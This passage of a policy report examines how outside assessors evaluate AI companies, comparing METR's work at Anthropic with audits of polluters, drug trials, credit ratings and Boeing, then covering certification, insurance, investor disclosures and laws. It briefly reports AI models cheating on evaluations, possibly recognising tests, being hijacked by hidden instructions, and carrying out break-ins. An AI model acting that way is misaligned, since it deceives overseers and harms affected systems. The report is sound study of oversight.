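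Cotra expects three benefits from what she calls "evidence transparency". AI companies could learn from one another's safety practices, which they find hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and they have less to gain from moving fast than the companies' employees do. Readers could also judge the evaluators, so companies would find it harder to get away with hiring lenient ones.

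Cotra says METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to evidence transparency. METR published its methods in an appendix, though not its prompts or code, and Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she can. But METR acknowledged that its acceleration assessment had not achieved evidence transparency.

Her first benefit and McCandlish's main objection both rest on companies learning from what their competitors publish. The case for publication is stronger for evidence about safety practices, which can help competitors monitor their models, than for evidence about what accelerates research, which can help them build dangerous models faster. Details of safeguards can be hazardous too, as the OpenAI pilot showed. A company can reduce that risk by fixing a vulnerability before publishing it, but it has no similar way to make a training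 method useless to competitors.

Redaction also weakens estimates more than findings of failure. A short description may be enough for readers to understand how a monitoring system failed, but they need the data to judge an estimate that research is twice as fast. Anthropic's redactions therefore made the acceleration assessment especially hard to judge, even if every one of them was justified.

### Can six people cover a company?

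Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed METR's access to Anthropic but told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience with the process. METR's team has to design its own evaluations while also reading risk reviews, training records and incident reports. Krell expects the team to spend most of its effort keeping up and to leave some material unreviewed. In his experience of security audits, two people can find real problems in the areas they reach but can say little about the rest.

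If the four researchers on the acceleration assessment worked full-time for eleven weeks, they spent 44 working weeks on one question. Six people would have 312 working weeks in a year before holidays, enough for roughly seven investigations of that size. They could examine several of the most important risks but could not continuously check everything Anthropic does. A clean report from them would be most informative if they stated which areas they had and had not examined.

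Experience will make some investigations quicker, and the embedded team can ask colleagues questions without negotiating a new project each time. But METR would need more people to cover much more of the company. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Beth Barnes told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its recent fundraising. OpenAI has now engaged METR as well, so both companies need time from the same small group of evaluators.

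## What happened in other industries when the assessed firm chose or paid the assessor?

Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside assessors more access, but still choose which assessors get it. Factories, banks and manufacturers have chosen or paid their own assessors for decades, long enough for researchers to measure how this affects the results.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how industrial plants got their auditors, then measured whether the auditors became more truthful (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

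Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases. An auditor could keep the same client for only three years in a row, and one caught filing false reports could lose its certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review.

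The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
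- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also learned what the plants were really emitting from the colleges' repeat checks. The colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, in the same places and with the same methods. Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked some plants that were under the old system, without warning the auditors.

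| Readings late in the second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that the repeat checks put there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of the soot and dust readings were over the limit. The repeat checks found 59%.

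Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. Their skills and access were the same in both cases, so the terms of their work must explain much of the false reporting. The conflict of interest also affected what auditors found out, because a firm that already knows which answer its client wants has little reason to pay a laboratory for tests.

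More truthful audits led to cleaner plants. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mainly because of cleaner waste water. This estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to 0.11 if those plants' readings are capped. The improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator penalized extreme violations much more often than small ones. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was slightly too high.

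Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the effect of each is much less certain. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and an auditor who needed to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. A reformer who copied only one change could not expect the same results. The experiment was also short, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors if it had continued.

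### Drug companies that test their own products

Medicine offers the best evidence on company-produced assessments, because manufacturers run or fund many of the trials of their own drugs. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that evaluates medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that the product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

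The sponsored studies scored no worse on the standard checks for bias, and did better on blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways a sponsor can influence an otherwise well-run study, such as choosing the question, the analysis or which results to publish.

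*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors, to account for the possibility that companies simply sponsor trials of better drugs. According to Drug Discovery News, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial. ScienceBlog reports that the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by its maker alone, but in only one of the three with other funding. Oostrom found that publication bias, where unfavourable results are less likely to be published, was important. She suggests that registering trials in advance may help.

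Industry-funded studies do not always report more favourable results. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between industry funding and the size of effects in cardiovascular trials, but only 12% of the trials had no industry funding, so the comparison was weak. In animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports favourable results in 47% of industry-sponsored studies and 72% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, but a company would have reason to want accurate results at this stage, because it still has to decide whether to pay for expensive human trials. An AI company may likewise be more careful with the tests that guide its own decisions than with the account it publishes.

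### Credit ratings and shopping for an assessor

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P), which had charged investors, followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, and the gap closed. The increase occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

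Far more money was at stake in the 2000s, when investment banks turned risky mortgages into complex securities and needed AAA ratings, the highest grade, to sell them widely. Senator Carl Levin's subcommittee investigated the rating agencies. According to *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010), the three largest agencies doubled their revenue between 2002 and 2007, to over $6 billion a year, with most of the increase coming from rating complex products. One S&P analyst complained of having to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share", referring to two kinds of risky mortgage. By 2010, 93% of the AAA subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 91% of those issued in 2007 had been cut to junk status.

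Banks could also shop for ratings by approaching several agencies and using the most generous, which inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that securities rated by only one agency were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded. The difference was 13.8 points among those initially rated AAA.

Ratings shopping was only part of the problem, since more than 80% of the securities had ratings from two or three agencies. Benmelech and Dlugosz also blame statistical models that underestimated how many borrowers could default at once. Levin adds that the agencies had little data on how the newer kinds of mortgage would perform. Several agencies could therefore agree on a rating and all be wrong.

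Large legal settlements with the US government did not stop credit rating agencies from favoring the firms that pay them. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studied loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls. When a downgrade would cost the borrower one standard deviation more, the chance of a downgrade in any quarter was 26% lower, and this pattern was no weaker after the settlements. The banks that made these loans charged extra for the risk of inflated ratings, then sold the loans more often. Later investors, such as mutual funds, demanded less compensation for the same risk, so the least informed buyers probably lost most.

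Some research is more favourable to issuer-paid ratings. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they started charging issuers, and interprets the higher ratings that Jiang and colleagues found as more informative. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes evidence that ratings paid for by investors can also lean towards what those investors prefer, though scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduces the bias.

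*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* argues that ratings were probably distorted more by regulators' reliance on them than by who paid for them. For example, US rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated assets and barred some pension funds from buying low-rated ones. Many buyers therefore wanted a high rating whether or not it was accurate.

### When the assessor already works inside

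The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let selected employees of aircraft makers approve parts of a design on its behalf, because the agency lacks the staff to check everything and the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. But the manufacturer still pays and manages these employees.

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing first planned to let the software move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after test flights. Key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, in October 2018 and March 2019.

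In a simulator test years earlier, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. US guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that some of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test and did not tell the agency. It also published a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing's staff therefore knew more than the FAA's engineers, but that knowledge did not reliably reach the people deciding whether the aircraft was safe.

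Outside auditors paid by the companies they audit have also failed to expose serious problems in those companies' accounts. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters. In 2000, Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. In Germany, EY audited the payments company Wirecard for about a decade before Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. For several years, EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee, although it could have asked the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money at any time.

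### Testing laboratories that kept their reputation

Manufacturers also choose and pay the laboratories that test many household products, yet some of these laboratories have stayed trustworthy for generations. Underwriters Laboratories, whose commercial business is now UL Solutions, has tested electrical goods in the United States since 1894. Insurers, retailers and building inspectors still rely on its safety mark.

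Several conditions make it easier for such a laboratory to be honest. It tests against detailed written standards, so another laboratory can repeat the work and a lenient result is hard to defend. It has thousands of clients and does not depend on any one of them. If an approved heater catches fire, investigators can often trace the fire to the heater, and the laboratory's mark loses value. Inspectors also visit factories unannounced to check that the goods still match the sample that passed. A US government programme recognises laboratories to test workplace equipment, and can withdraw that recognition. Insurers supported the laboratory in its early years, and they wanted accurate tests because they paid for fire damage.

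The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier that PIP paid, approved PIP's quality system. TÜV announced its visits in advance and did not test the implants, so PIP could hide the silicone before the inspectors arrived.

### Which lessons apply to AI

The repeat checks in Gujarat worked because two competent teams could measure the same pollutant and expect similar answers. Two AI assessors often can't expect similar answers. METR, for example, found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating. A bonus for matching a second assessor would therefore mostly reward using the same method. Repeat checks would work better for narrower claims, such as that a safety filter was running, that a published score can be reproduced, or that the model on sale is the one the assessor tested.

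Random assignment is also harder in AI because there are so few qualified assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified for the same job, whereas some AI assessors specialise in one kind of risk. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn about a client, and longer assignments would suit AI companies better than frequent changes. Even with few assessors to choose from, a company could give up the power to dismiss one over an unfavourable report.

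AI assessors have few potential clients, so their market resembles the one for mortgage securities more than the one for household appliances. An assessor's concern for its reputation can partly offset the pressure to please those clients. Duflo and colleagues note that this incentive is stronger when there are few auditors, but that even very concentrated markets in the United States have failed to keep reports reliable without oversight.

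The rating agencies' experience also shows how assessments can become outdated. S&P made its model for mortgage securities much stricter in July 2006 but did not retest the securities it had already rated. Retesting would probably have led to downgrades. AI assessors must also decide whether to retest older models when they develop a better test, because people may still be relying on models that passed an easier one. AI systems can also change after they are assessed. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that its findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

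The evidence from medicine applies to AI with less adaptation, because AI companies also choose the questions, run the tests and decide what to publish. Good methods in a system card therefore don't prove that the card is unbiased. The Boeing case applies most directly to proposals that would let a company's own safety staff certify its models for a regulator. METR's embedded evaluators at Anthropic are in a better position than Boeing's delegates because METR employs them. They could still repeat EY's mistake by accepting a company document when they could check the original records.

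More truthful reports may also have little effect if nobody acts on them. In Gujarat, plants that were slightly over the pollution limit did not clean up even when their auditors became more honest, because they had little to fear from the regulator. An AI company would likewise have little reason to fix a problem if its customers ignored a bad assessment.

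## How do buyers, licensees and insurers use the two kinds of assessment?

An AI company has more reason to fix a safety problem if the problem could cost it a sale, an insurance policy or an investment. The people who make those decisions stand to lose different things, so they look for different information:

| Decision-maker | What it most needs to know | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Company buying an AI service | How often the service will make mistakes or leak data in its own work | Certificates, answers to a questionnaire, a trial before signing |
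| Firm that builds a model into its own product or resells it through a cloud platform | The same for its customers, and whether the developer may change the model | Technical documents, notice of changes, compensation for claims |
| Government purchaser | Whether the system is safe for public services and the people who depend on them | An outside audit as a condition of the contract |
| Insurer | How many claims to expect, how large, and whether they could all come at once | Tests before it offers cover, limits, exclusions |
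| Investor | What could reduce the company's value | Information for which the company is legally liable |

Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher who led *Frontier AI Auditing*, thinks several of these groups could push AI companies into outside audits. Kahn (2026) reports some of his examples in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*: a big customer could ask for an audit before buying, and an insurer could require one before covering a business that relies on an AI model.

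Firms that license models onward have to check which service an assessment covers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's checks on customers vary by access channel. A firm that offers Claude through a cloud platform therefore can't assume that Anthropic's description of its own service applies there.

### Certificates for corporate buyers

Assessing every supplier from scratch takes time and expertise that many purchasing departments lack, so suppliers offer them certificates. Three are especially relevant to AI. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a supplier's general controls, such as those protecting customer data. ISO 42001 certifies that a company has a system for managing AI. AIUC-1 covers AI agents and comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for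 auditors, announced in May that it held all three.

| Certificate | What the assessor examines | Who stands behind it | Does it cover the model's most serious risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The supplier's general controls | The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body | No |
| ISO 42001 | How the organisation manages AI | Accredited certification bodies | Only through the company's process for managing risk |
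| AIUC-1 | How a particular agent behaves, and the controls around it | AIUC, which accredits the auditors itself | Slightly, through controls against misuse |

Ordinary security certificates may not cover most of what goes wrong with AI. Erin Kenneally says that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Her company, DLTASKOP, sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so she has an interest in that conclusion. But it is plausible, since a password policy doesn't prevent a chatbot from promising a customer a refund that doesn't exist.

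AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, comes closer to covering what a buyer needs to know. According to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), certification puts a product through more than 5,000 simulated attacks that imitate real failures, such as made-up answers and hidden instructions that hijack an agent. Schellman (2026), the first audit firm to take part, explains that AIUC runs the tests and issues the certificate, while the audit firm collects evidence and writes the report. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, so the results are less likely to be out of date than those of a single test before release.

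The certificate provides much less information about catastrophic risks. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a control under which companies "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse, so a written description may be enough to meet it. An agent may also run on another developer's model, and the agent's certificate would not show how that developer trained the model or uses it internally. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if an auditor has also examined that model.

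Suppliers have considerable influence over what an AIUC-1 certification covers. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the framework does not define "AI agent". The supplier chooses the auditor and decides which product to certify, with which tools and data. Zeltser advises buyers to check that the audit covered the version they will use and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

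Zeltser is most concerned that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares AIUC to credit rating agencies that take fees from the companies they rate. AIUC's founders reply that lenient certification would lose them money on insurance claims.

Their reply is partly persuasive, since rating agencies did not have to cover investors' losses. But the incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, provided underwriting for the insurance when the coding platform Lovable gained its certificate in August 2026. The incentive is also absent for any harm that the policy does not cover.

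AIUC also has ties to the AI industry. Fortune (2025) lists Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among its early investors. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AICPA joined AIUC in offering a certification that the two call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems. AIUC gains the backing of the AICPA, which developed SOC 2, but as a partner the AICPA also has an interest in the certification's success.

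### What insurers cover

Many businesses have had "silent" cover for AI, meaning their policies neither mention nor exclude it. For example, a cyber policy might pay for a data leak through an AI tool. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes how insurers are moving away from silent cover by adding exclusions, lowering limits, offering separate AI cover and asking customers how they use AI.

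In January 2026, the insurance data company Verisk released three optional exclusions for generative AI. Its standard wording appears in most American commercial policies. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes what each removes from a general liability policy:

- The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation.
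- A narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- The third excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy that covers products and completed work.

By August, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. Some have proposed their own wording. W. R. Berkley's would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. AIG also asked for permission to exclude AI-related claims but said it had no immediate plans to do so. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that exclusions will spread to other policies, such as those covering company directors.

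Sources disagree about how many businesses have already lost cover. Kenneally says many have lost it without knowing, but Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) argues that ordinary policies still cover many AI losses. Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026) reports that most insurers' policies still did not address AI in September, which could lead to disputes over claims. A business therefore needs to read its own policy before assuming that insurance will pay for an AI mistake.

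A blanket exclusion does nothing to encourage safety assessments, because a company loses its cover whether the model it chose was thoroughly audited or never tested.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by aicentral, says insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but are much more worried that a widely used model could fail for thousands of customers at the same time.

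An insurer might cover 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of AI. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year and very rarely more than $20 million. If all the businesses use the same model, and it fails for all of them at once an average of once in 100 years, the insurer still pays an average of $10 million a year, but it pays $1 billion in the year of the failure. An audit that halved the chance of failure would halve the average cost, but the insurer would still need to be able to pay $1 billion.

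Some insurers link cover to assessment. In February 2026, the voice company ElevenLabs became the first to put into effect an insurance policy based on AIUC-1 certification. The policy covers mistakes such as an agent giving a customer wrong information, and certification was a condition of cover. Brundage and colleagues hope for a more complex arrangement, in which insurers offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models.

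Catastrophes are much harder to insure. Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that insurers have no trusted outside basis for evaluating such risks. Both were promoting a bill to license outside verifiers, and Freedman runs Fathom, which helps fund Brundage's institute. Better evidence would help insurers set a price, but it would not give them enough money to pay for a global disaster. Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance is more likely to work for the everyday risks of using AI than for the fundamentally uncertain risks of developing it.

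### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus devoted 93 of its 335 pages to those risks. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had used 38 of more than 250 pages in its own, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. It also wrote that it could not guarantee its safeguards would be adequate, and that someone might disable them by accident, as had happened on its contractor platforms. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes a draft that describes models' possible awareness of tests as "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

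A company writes its own prospectus, as it does its system card, but under different pressures. The State of AI, a news and commentary site, points out that a company is legally liable for what it tells investors about risk. Shareholders may sue if the company leaves out a danger it knew about, but they have little to complain about if a warning proves unnecessary. Companies therefore tend to list everything that might go wrong.

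The warnings in the prospectus are weaker evidence of danger than an admission that something has already failed. Investors learn from them that a catastrophe could happen, but not how likely Anthropic thinks it is. For that they also need Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company judged the risk to be "low". The two documents are compatible because an unlikely disaster is still possible.

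The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety. Hindustan Times notes that the draft S-1 gave no figure for safety spending. Anthropic had said elsewhere, though, that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing power in a sample week in July.

The warnings did not deter investors. Anthropic's offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and the price rose more than 34% on the first day of trading, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The price also reflects Anthropic's rapid growth, so it is weak evidence of how investors judged the risks.

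Investors have good reason to care about some safety problems. In *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research told the L.A. Times that the more immediate issue was whether misbehaving models would stop Anthropic from expanding. But the possibility that AI kills everyone hardly affects an investment decision because, as thezvi observes, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically in that case.

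### Do audits reward safer companies?

Brundage and colleagues argue that without credible audits the AI market is prone to adverse selection, in which worse products drive out better ones because buyers can't tell them apart. A careless developer can make similar safety claims to a careful one while spending less on safety work. If audits let buyers and insurers see the difference, careful developers could win more customers and better insurance terms.

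For example, suppose a careful developer spends $80 per customer and a careless one spends $60. The careful developer's product is worth $100 to a customer, but the careless developer's is worth only $70 because it causes $30 of harm. If half the products come from careful developers and customers can't tell them apart, customers will pay at most the average value of $85. At that price, the careful developer earns $5 per customer and the careless one earns $25. If products from careful developers fall below a third of the market, those developers lose money.

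With a credible audit that costs $5 per customer, the careful developer can charge $100 and earn $15. The careless one can charge only $70 and earns $10, so being careful is now more profitable.

The result changes if some of the harm falls on people other than the customers. If customers suffer only half of the $30, the careless product is worth $85 to them and its developer earns $25, compared with $15 for the careful developer. The careless product is more profitable even though everyone can read an accurate audit and society would be better off with the careful one.

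A buyer can rationally ignore the most serious risks. A bank that uses a model to answer customers will lose money when the model gives wrong answers, but if the same model helped someone make a biological weapon, almost all the victims would have no connection to the bank.

Sellers' behaviour partly supports Brundage and colleagues. ElevenLabs, Lovable and Fieldguide went through certification and then advertised it, presumably because they expected customers to value it. AIUC claims that over 95% of corporate AI pilots never reach full use, with legal and security worries among the main reasons. That would imply strong demand for assurance, but AIUC has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells assurance. Zeltser adds that a supplier may seek a certificate before any buyer asks for it, because it helps the supplier frame the conversation about security. A seller's certificate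 therefore doesn't prove that buyers will pay more for a safer product.

These certificates also mainly cover harms that a customer would notice, such as wrong answers and leaked data. Customers' response to the 2026 hacking incidents gives the argument less support. Anthropic disclosed several break-ins by its models between July and September, and its revenue still grew by 45% in that quarter. thezvi considered that growth disappointing by Anthropic's standards, but he blamed unpopular models, stronger competition and data retention rules. The growth is only weak evidence that customers didn't care about the incidents, because they may take longer than one quarter to switch supplier.

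Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that markets have limits, because some developers have little interest in selling to businesses and others may gain a short-term advantage by cutting corners. Two of Brundage's co-authors have a stake in the argument because they work for AIUC, which helps fund his institute.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

Even buyers who want an audit may hope that another buyer will pay for it. If an audit costs $1 million and is worth $5,000 to each of 1,000 customers, it is worth $5 million to them together, but none of them would buy it alone. The developer could pay for the audit and add $1,000 to each customer's bill, but the auditor would then have a conflict of interest because the developer would be its client.

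A very large customer could solve the problem more easily. According to the L.A. Times, two customers without long-term contracts supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of almost $4.6 billion. They paid roughly $1.1 billion between them, so a $1 million audit would have added about 0.1% to their combined bill. They could also threaten to leave. But such a customer would probably focus on its own risks and might keep the results private.

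Developers can also benefit from other developers' audits. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident at any leading AI company could cause a public backlash that harms Anthropic. Each developer therefore gains if its rivals are careful, but has to pay for its own safety work. Brundage and colleagues worry that responsible companies will be at a disadvantage if only some companies take part. According to thezvi, Anthropic is willing to host embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but says that its other proposals for slowing development need the whole industry to take part.

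Government purchasers are large enough to help, and they have more reason than a private company to consider harm to the public. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require an audit at a stated assurance level before they buy AI for sensitive work such as health care and defence, and to insist that the leading developers carry insurance that explicitly covers AI. Smaller buyers could then use the published audit results without paying for them. Purchasing requirements would not reach developers that don't sell to governments.

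### A hospital's choice

A hospital might want a model to summarise patient records before appointments. The developer of Model A has published a 200-page report on its own tests, past incidents and known weaknesses, which no outsider has checked. The developer of Model B has published very little, but an outside laboratory tested its model on 300 patient records and found no serious errors in the summaries.

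The laboratory's result is useful because it concerns the job the hospital wants done. But finding no errors in 300 summaries shows only, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is below about 1%. If the hospital produces 50,000 summaries a year, as many as 500 could still contain a serious error. The laboratory's records may also have been tidier than the hospital's, and the developer may have commissioned several tests and published the best.

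Model A's developer reports serious errors in 0.2% of 5,000 summaries. This figure is more precise, but the developer chose the records and decided which errors were serious.

The hospital can find out more by running both models on 300 of its own records. If a clinician needs ten minutes to check each of the 600 summaries, the trial will take 100 hours, which is a modest amount of time for a system that will affect thousands of patients. The hospital can then reject a model that does clearly worse.

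If the two models do about equally well in the hospital's trial, Model A is the better choice. The hospital has now tested for itself what the laboratory tested, so the laboratory's result adds little. The hospital cannot discover a developer's past incidents by itself, and only Model A's developer has described its own. A small clinic that couldn't run a trial would have more use for the laboratory's test, provided that it covered the current version and records similar to the clinic's.

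Before signing, the hospital should ask for a SOC 2 report, because the product will handle confidential records. AIUC-1 would become more relevant if the model could also take actions, such as booking appointments. The Cloud Security Alliance lists health care among the industries the certificate suits. The contract should require the developer to report incidents and announce changes to the model, so that the hospital can repeat its trial. The hospital also needs to check whether its own insurance excludes harm from generative AI.

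Neither the trial nor the laboratory's test shows whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The hospital might have to treat the victims of an attack, but its choice of supplier would barely change the chance of one. The hospital can still ask both developers whether an external reviewer with internal access has examined their claims. Asking takes little effort, and a developer that hears the same question from many customers has a commercial reason to arrange a review.

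## What do laws and public commitments require?

A rule can make safety assessments more useful to readers by requiring a company to have outsiders assess its systems, so that a second opinion no longer depends on the company's goodwill. It can also punish false statements, which gives readers more reason to believe what the company writes about itself.

In the earlier two-number model, a penalty for false statements lowers s, the chance that a problem the company has noticed never reaches readers. It doesn't raise d, the chance that the company notices the problem. It could even lower d, because a company that never looked for a failure can't be penalized for lying about it. Compulsory outside assessment adds another chance of noticing the problem, but the size of that chance depends on the access the rule gives assessors.

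| Rule | Outside assessment | The company's own statements | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Required before a model goes on the market, with two exceptions | The AI Act allows fines for misleading the regulator | Companies choose whether to sign |
| California's SB 53 | Not required, but the company must disclose how far outsiders were involved | Up to $1 million for a false or misleading statement | In force |
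| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | An auditor checks whether the company complies | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Promised | No penalty | Signed in September 2026 |

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large cyberattacks, loss of control and help with biological weapons. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how a company can meet that duty. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act in another way.

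Before a signatory puts a model on the market, independent external evaluators must test it for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process or was on sale before the Code came out. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. A more capable flagship model would rarely qualify.
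- The company can't find qualified evaluators, despite starting early and, for example, keeping a public call open for 20 business days. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Evaluators qualify if they have significant expertise in the risk, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. For evaluation teams in general, the Code suggests a relevant PhD, a widely used test of their own design or three years' work in the field.

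The Code defines adequate access as much more than outsiders usually get. It includes, as appropriate, the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with relevant training data and earlier test results. The Code gives 20 business days (four weeks) as a suitable period for most tests, which is at least a week longer than outsiders had with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Signatories may not store or analyse an evaluator's tests without permission, which protects the questions for later use.

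The words "as appropriate" allow companies to offer less. Also, the main trigger for outside testing is putting a model on the market, so a model that a company uses only internally may never trigger it.

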